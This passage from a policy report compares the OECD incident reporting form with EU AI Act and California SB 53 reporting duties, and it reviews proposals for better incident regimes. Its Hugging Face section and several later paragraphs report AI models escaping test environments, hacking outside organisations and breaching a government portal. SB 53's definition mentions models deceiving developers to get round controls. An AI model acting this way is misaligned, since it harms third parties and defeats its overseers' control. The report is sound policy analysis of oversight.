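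The format does not yet solve a problem that McGregor and Kathrin Grosse raised in *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, which the OECD published on its website in August 2025. They argue that the form lacks information that security teams need when somebody deliberately attacks an AI system. For example, if people can alter their faces to become invisible to a security camera, the right response depends on how many people know the trick and whether other cameras share the same components. A public report could also teach the trick to more attackers. McGregor and Grosse suggest adding fields for security incidents or handling them through a separate process. ETSI lists a third part of its specification, a "Security Container", which appears to be for this purpose.

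### The test that has not begun

The OECD planned to test the form by letting people submit incidents to AIM, which Perset and colleagues wrote would provide "a real-world environment" for evaluating the framework. They also encouraged national authorities to try it. The test through AIM had not begun by 2 December 2026, 21 months after the framework came out. On its methodology page, the OECD still described the submission process as "currently being developed".

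AIM's labels for news stories already cover some of the framework's criteria, but they show little about how the form works for people. The OECD still needs to find out whether victims understand the categories, how often they skip the date, and whether two people reporting the same event choose the same severity. It could test all of this fairly cheaply in a trial with a few hundred submitters.

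The OECD will also have to decide who checks the submissions. Perset and colleagues say that AIM could learn from how the AIID vets its submissions, but they do not set out a review process for AIM. Without one, open submissions would add unverified claims to a database that already misclassifies things such as a lifeguard's camera as hazards.

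## Whether the reporting laws of the EU and California fit the OECD form

Regulators in two countries can compare and add up their incident reports only if the countries use matching report fields, reporting thresholds, and channels for passing reports on. The OECD form mainly addresses the fields. The OECD's definitions could also serve as a threshold, but they don't require anyone to report, and the framework leaves each country to decide who sends reports to whom.

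### Two reporting duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act contains two duties to report a "serious incident". Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" (the legal term for the most capable models) to report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

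The European Commission published draft guidance and a template for Article 73 on 26 September 2025. According to its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, incident monitoring under the Act "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible", and a footnote reprints the OECD's definitions. The Commission invited comments until 7 November 2025, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). It does not seem to have published a final version since. The draft is visibly unfinished, with several lists ending in an ellipsis.

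Article 55 has its own template, which the Commission published on 4 November 2025, so the EU has two forms. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* notes that the template's fields follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

### The Article 73 template, field by field

The table compares the OECD's 29 criteria with the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). Asterisks mark the criteria that are mandatory in the OECD form.

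| OECD criteria | Article 73 template |
|---|---|
| Title* | No field |
| Description* | Free text on what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause |
| Relation to the AI system* | Part of the same free text, without categories |
| Submitter* | Role and full contact details |
| Supporting material* | No field |
| Severity* | No scale, since only serious incidents are reportable |
| Type of harm* | Eight boxes, such as death, harm to health and harm to property |
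| Date, country | Dates of the incident, its detection and the report; country of the responsible authority |
| Name and version, developer or deployer | Both, plus serial, batch and registration numbers |
| Amount of harm, breadth of deployment | Estimated number of users affected |
| Affected group, wrongful use | No field |
| Human rights, critical infrastructure | Boxes in the list of harms |
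| AI principles, industry | No field |
| Business function, task | Free text on the system's intended purpose |
| Autonomy, usage rights, interaction of several AI systems | No field |
| Role of the training data and the model | Free text on root causes |
| Action taken | Remedial, corrective and preventive actions |
| Steps to reproduce | No field |
| Additional information | General comments |

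Ten of the OECD form's 29 criteria, including two of the seven mandatory ones, have no counterpart in the template. The template resembles the forms that manufacturers fill in when a medical device fails, and it has some fields that the OECD form lacks. The authority gives each incident a reference number, and the provider marks each report as initial, follow-up or final and states whether it has already reported the incident under another law. These fields would make it much easier to recognise when two reports describe the same event, at least within one authority.

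An official could turn most Article 73 reports into valid OECD reports in a few minutes by writing a title, ticking "serious incident" and attaching the original as supporting material. The main work would be sorting the free text about causes into the OECD's categories. Converting OECD reports into Article 73 reports would often fail, because a valid OECD report can leave out the date, the product and its provider. The Commission could therefore supply data to an international collection more easily than it could use the reports it received from one.

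The European Commission cites the OECD's work and borrows its vocabulary, but it wrote its own form. ETSI's data format keeps all 29 criteria of the OECD framework, but its publication is not evidence that any authority collects reports with it.

### A higher threshold than the OECD's

The OECD form accepts any incident or hazard, while Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Providers have 15 days to report after they become aware of an incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people across several member states. They can send an incomplete report first if they need more time.

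The draft guidance settles some questions that the OECD left to each country. It counts a condition that requires hospital treatment as serious harm to health, which would include the harm to the four people who spent a week in hospital after drinking badly treated water. For property, the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price and leave the property unusable for its intended purpose. That test suits damaged objects, such as a wrecked machine, much better than lost money, such as the 830,000 euros that a woman sent to fraudsters.

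The Commission's draft narrows the threshold in other places. Infringements of fundamental rights count only if they significantly interfere with them "on a large scale", so one discriminatory decision by a hiring program could be an incident for the OECD but not reportable in the EU. The draft would also exclude harm from "wrong, unexpected use", while the OECD counts all misuse.

The draft also leaves some of the worst incidents to other reporting laws. Operators of water, gas and electricity supplies already have to report major disruptions under other EU laws, so the Commission proposes that, for AI systems in those sectors, Article 73 should cover only violations of fundamental rights. If an AI system at a waterworks let contaminated water through and somebody died, the report would probably go to the authorities for critical infrastructure or cybersecurity, and anyone who counted only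 AI Act reports would miss it. The same applies to AI in medical devices.

### When Article 73 starts to apply

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the EU postponed much of the law on high-risk AI through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the main requirements, now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

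The postponement does not mention Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that whatever the EU did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, the duty to report is therefore already in force. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III, so it is unclear which providers must currently report.

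Specialists have read the timetable for Article 73 differently. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats the article as applicable since August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing about the provisional deal, included incident reporting among the high-risk rules that lawmakers planned to delay. The literal reading seems stronger, but it matters little in practice if nobody can be sure who has to report. Many systems already on the market will also stay exempt after 2027 unless their providers significantly change the design. A steady flow of Article 73 reports, which would be the best source of data for the OECD, is unlikely before then.

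The Article 55 duty is older and clearer. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, reporting rules mostly come from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and set a deadline of 72 hours. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that they define an incident in essentially the same way as California's law.

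That definition is narrow. It covers four situations:

- theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, or tampering with them, if this leads to harm such as death or injury
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident
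- a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has been harmed. Most of what the OECD calls incidents would not qualify under SB 53, including the deepfake scam, a biased credit-scoring system and nearly everything in AIM. This is partly deliberate, since the law addresses extreme risks from a few companies. As a result, California's reports will overlap very little with the EU's Article 73 reports, even if both use the same fields.

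### The Hugging Face breach under each set of rules

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

Under the OECD's definitions this is almost certainly an incident, even though OpenAI was still testing the models, because Hugging Face at least had to deal with a break-in. It is as hard to judge whether the harm was serious here as in the deepfake scam. Even if the breach had done Hugging Face no harm, it would be a hazard, since models that break into other companies' systems could plausibly cause harm. OpenAI could have filled in the OECD form in any of these cases.

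It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the breach in the EU, where the relevant rule is Article 55 of the AI Act. Article 55 concerns AI models, but the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems. Fischer and Presta doubt that the definition covers the breach, because the breach killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. They add that Commission guidelines include cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act also exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue this exemption places testing outside the law.

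OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, publicly confirmed on 14 October that the AI Office had sent such requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name the companies.

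California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). That fits the text of the law, under which a loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

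The same event was therefore an incident for the OECD, a disputed case in the EU and below the threshold in California, where OpenAI is based. If California and the EU each published a count of mandatory reports, the breach might appear in only one, and adding fields to the OECD form would not fix this.

### Where the reports go

Even when two laws require a report of the same event, the reports go to different offices. Under Article 73, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident. The draft guidance explains little about what happens next, because its section on the Commission's role is a one-line note about an "Alert System". Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office will receive serious incident reports directly when it supervises a system, for example because one company built both the system and the underlying general-purpose model, according to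 Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Confidentiality limits what the EU can pass on. Information that companies provide under Article 55 falls under the AI Act's confidentiality rules, according to the amended text that the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This is reasonable because a report may describe a security hole that is still open. But even with a shared list of fields, a regulator in Japan or Brazil would need some arrangement with the EU before it could read the full report.

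Companies can also struggle to find the right office, or make little effort to find it. Fischer and Presta describe a case in which an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. It has since apologised for the delay. Australia is a member of the OECD, so the form was available to both sides, but they needed a named recipient and a deadline.

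### Reporting, investigating and escalating

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026, argues that current rules do not reliably get incidents reported, investigated or used to improve safety. The public learned about the recent breaches from researchers, government evaluators, the companies that built the agents and the companies the agents broke into. Kara makes seven recommendations:

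1. require reports of near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases
4. make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. test "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry

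The OECD's definitions already cover the events in the first two, but reporting them to the OECD is voluntary, and Kara wants to make it compulsory. The other five mostly concern what people do before or after somebody fills in a form, but the fifth affects the form directly, because a developer that has deleted its logs cannot give the steps to reproduce an incident.

Safe harbours might matter most for the quality of the answers. The Commission already concedes that reporting under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out, and the Article 73 template has a similar disclaimer. These disclaimers probably help a little, but they do not guarantee that a report's facts will not be used against the company.

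The first recommendation is in tension with a concern, dating from the OECD's 2022 consultations, that compulsory reporting would discourage companies from volunteering near misses. The events of 2026 weaken that concern. Companies disclosed several breaches voluntarily, but sometimes late. Fischer and Presta note that Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and disclosed it only when a newspaper asked.

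*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines when authorities should take the later step of escalating an incident, meaning passing it on for an international response. It sets out eight criteria and applies them to ten incidents, considering at each step what evidence would have been available. Five incidents came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The paper then uses the difficult cases to identify weaknesses in the AI Act and SB 53.

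The EU and California laws mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed. This is a weakness because a developer may see its model help somebody with a biological weapon but never learn what that person did next. The World Health Organization avoids this problem for diseases by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox. A second weakness is that both laws treat each incident separately. At its peak, the Grok chatbot generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate as moderate harm even though the total harm was severe.

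The thresholds are also hard to use. The AI Act's "serious harm" gives developers nothing to measure. SB 53's $1 billion threshold is measurable but excludes almost all harm below that amount. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms, which combine several moderate limits, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or 100,000 euros in losses. Some harms also have no start or end. For example, OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate of such harms and escalating when it changes abnormally.

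The test is small, and Gomez and colleagues were testing their own criteria. Their framework also excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they describe as a near miss, even though one of the eight criteria is meant to cover near misses. Still, the flaws they identify are visible in the laws' wording, and the Hugging Face breach is a good example of the first flaw.

The OECD answers these criticisms by saying that its framework complements national rules, and that each country should decide what is serious and how to respond. That is reasonable for an organisation that cannot pass laws. Gomez and colleagues partly support this position, arguing that nobody can monitor rates of harm until companies and regulators agree on categories. The OECD's definition of an incident also includes "a series of events", which would let somebody report thousands of deepfakes as one incident.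 But if national thresholds differ as much as the EU's and California's do, common categories will mostly help people compare the reports that exist.

### The Hiroshima framework and the Paris Call

The OECD runs a second reporting framework with a confusingly similar name. The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which also dates from February 2025, lets companies describe how they apply the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. They answer questions about how they identify risks, test models and manage security, and the OECD publishes the answers. Both frameworks are voluntary, but the common reporting framework is for describing a particular incident, while companies can use the Hiroshima framework to explain how they handle incidents in general.

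The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 comes closer to providing the missing channel. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories will need to agree on what an alert should contain. The OECD form would be an obvious starting point, provided they make the date and the name of the system compulsory.
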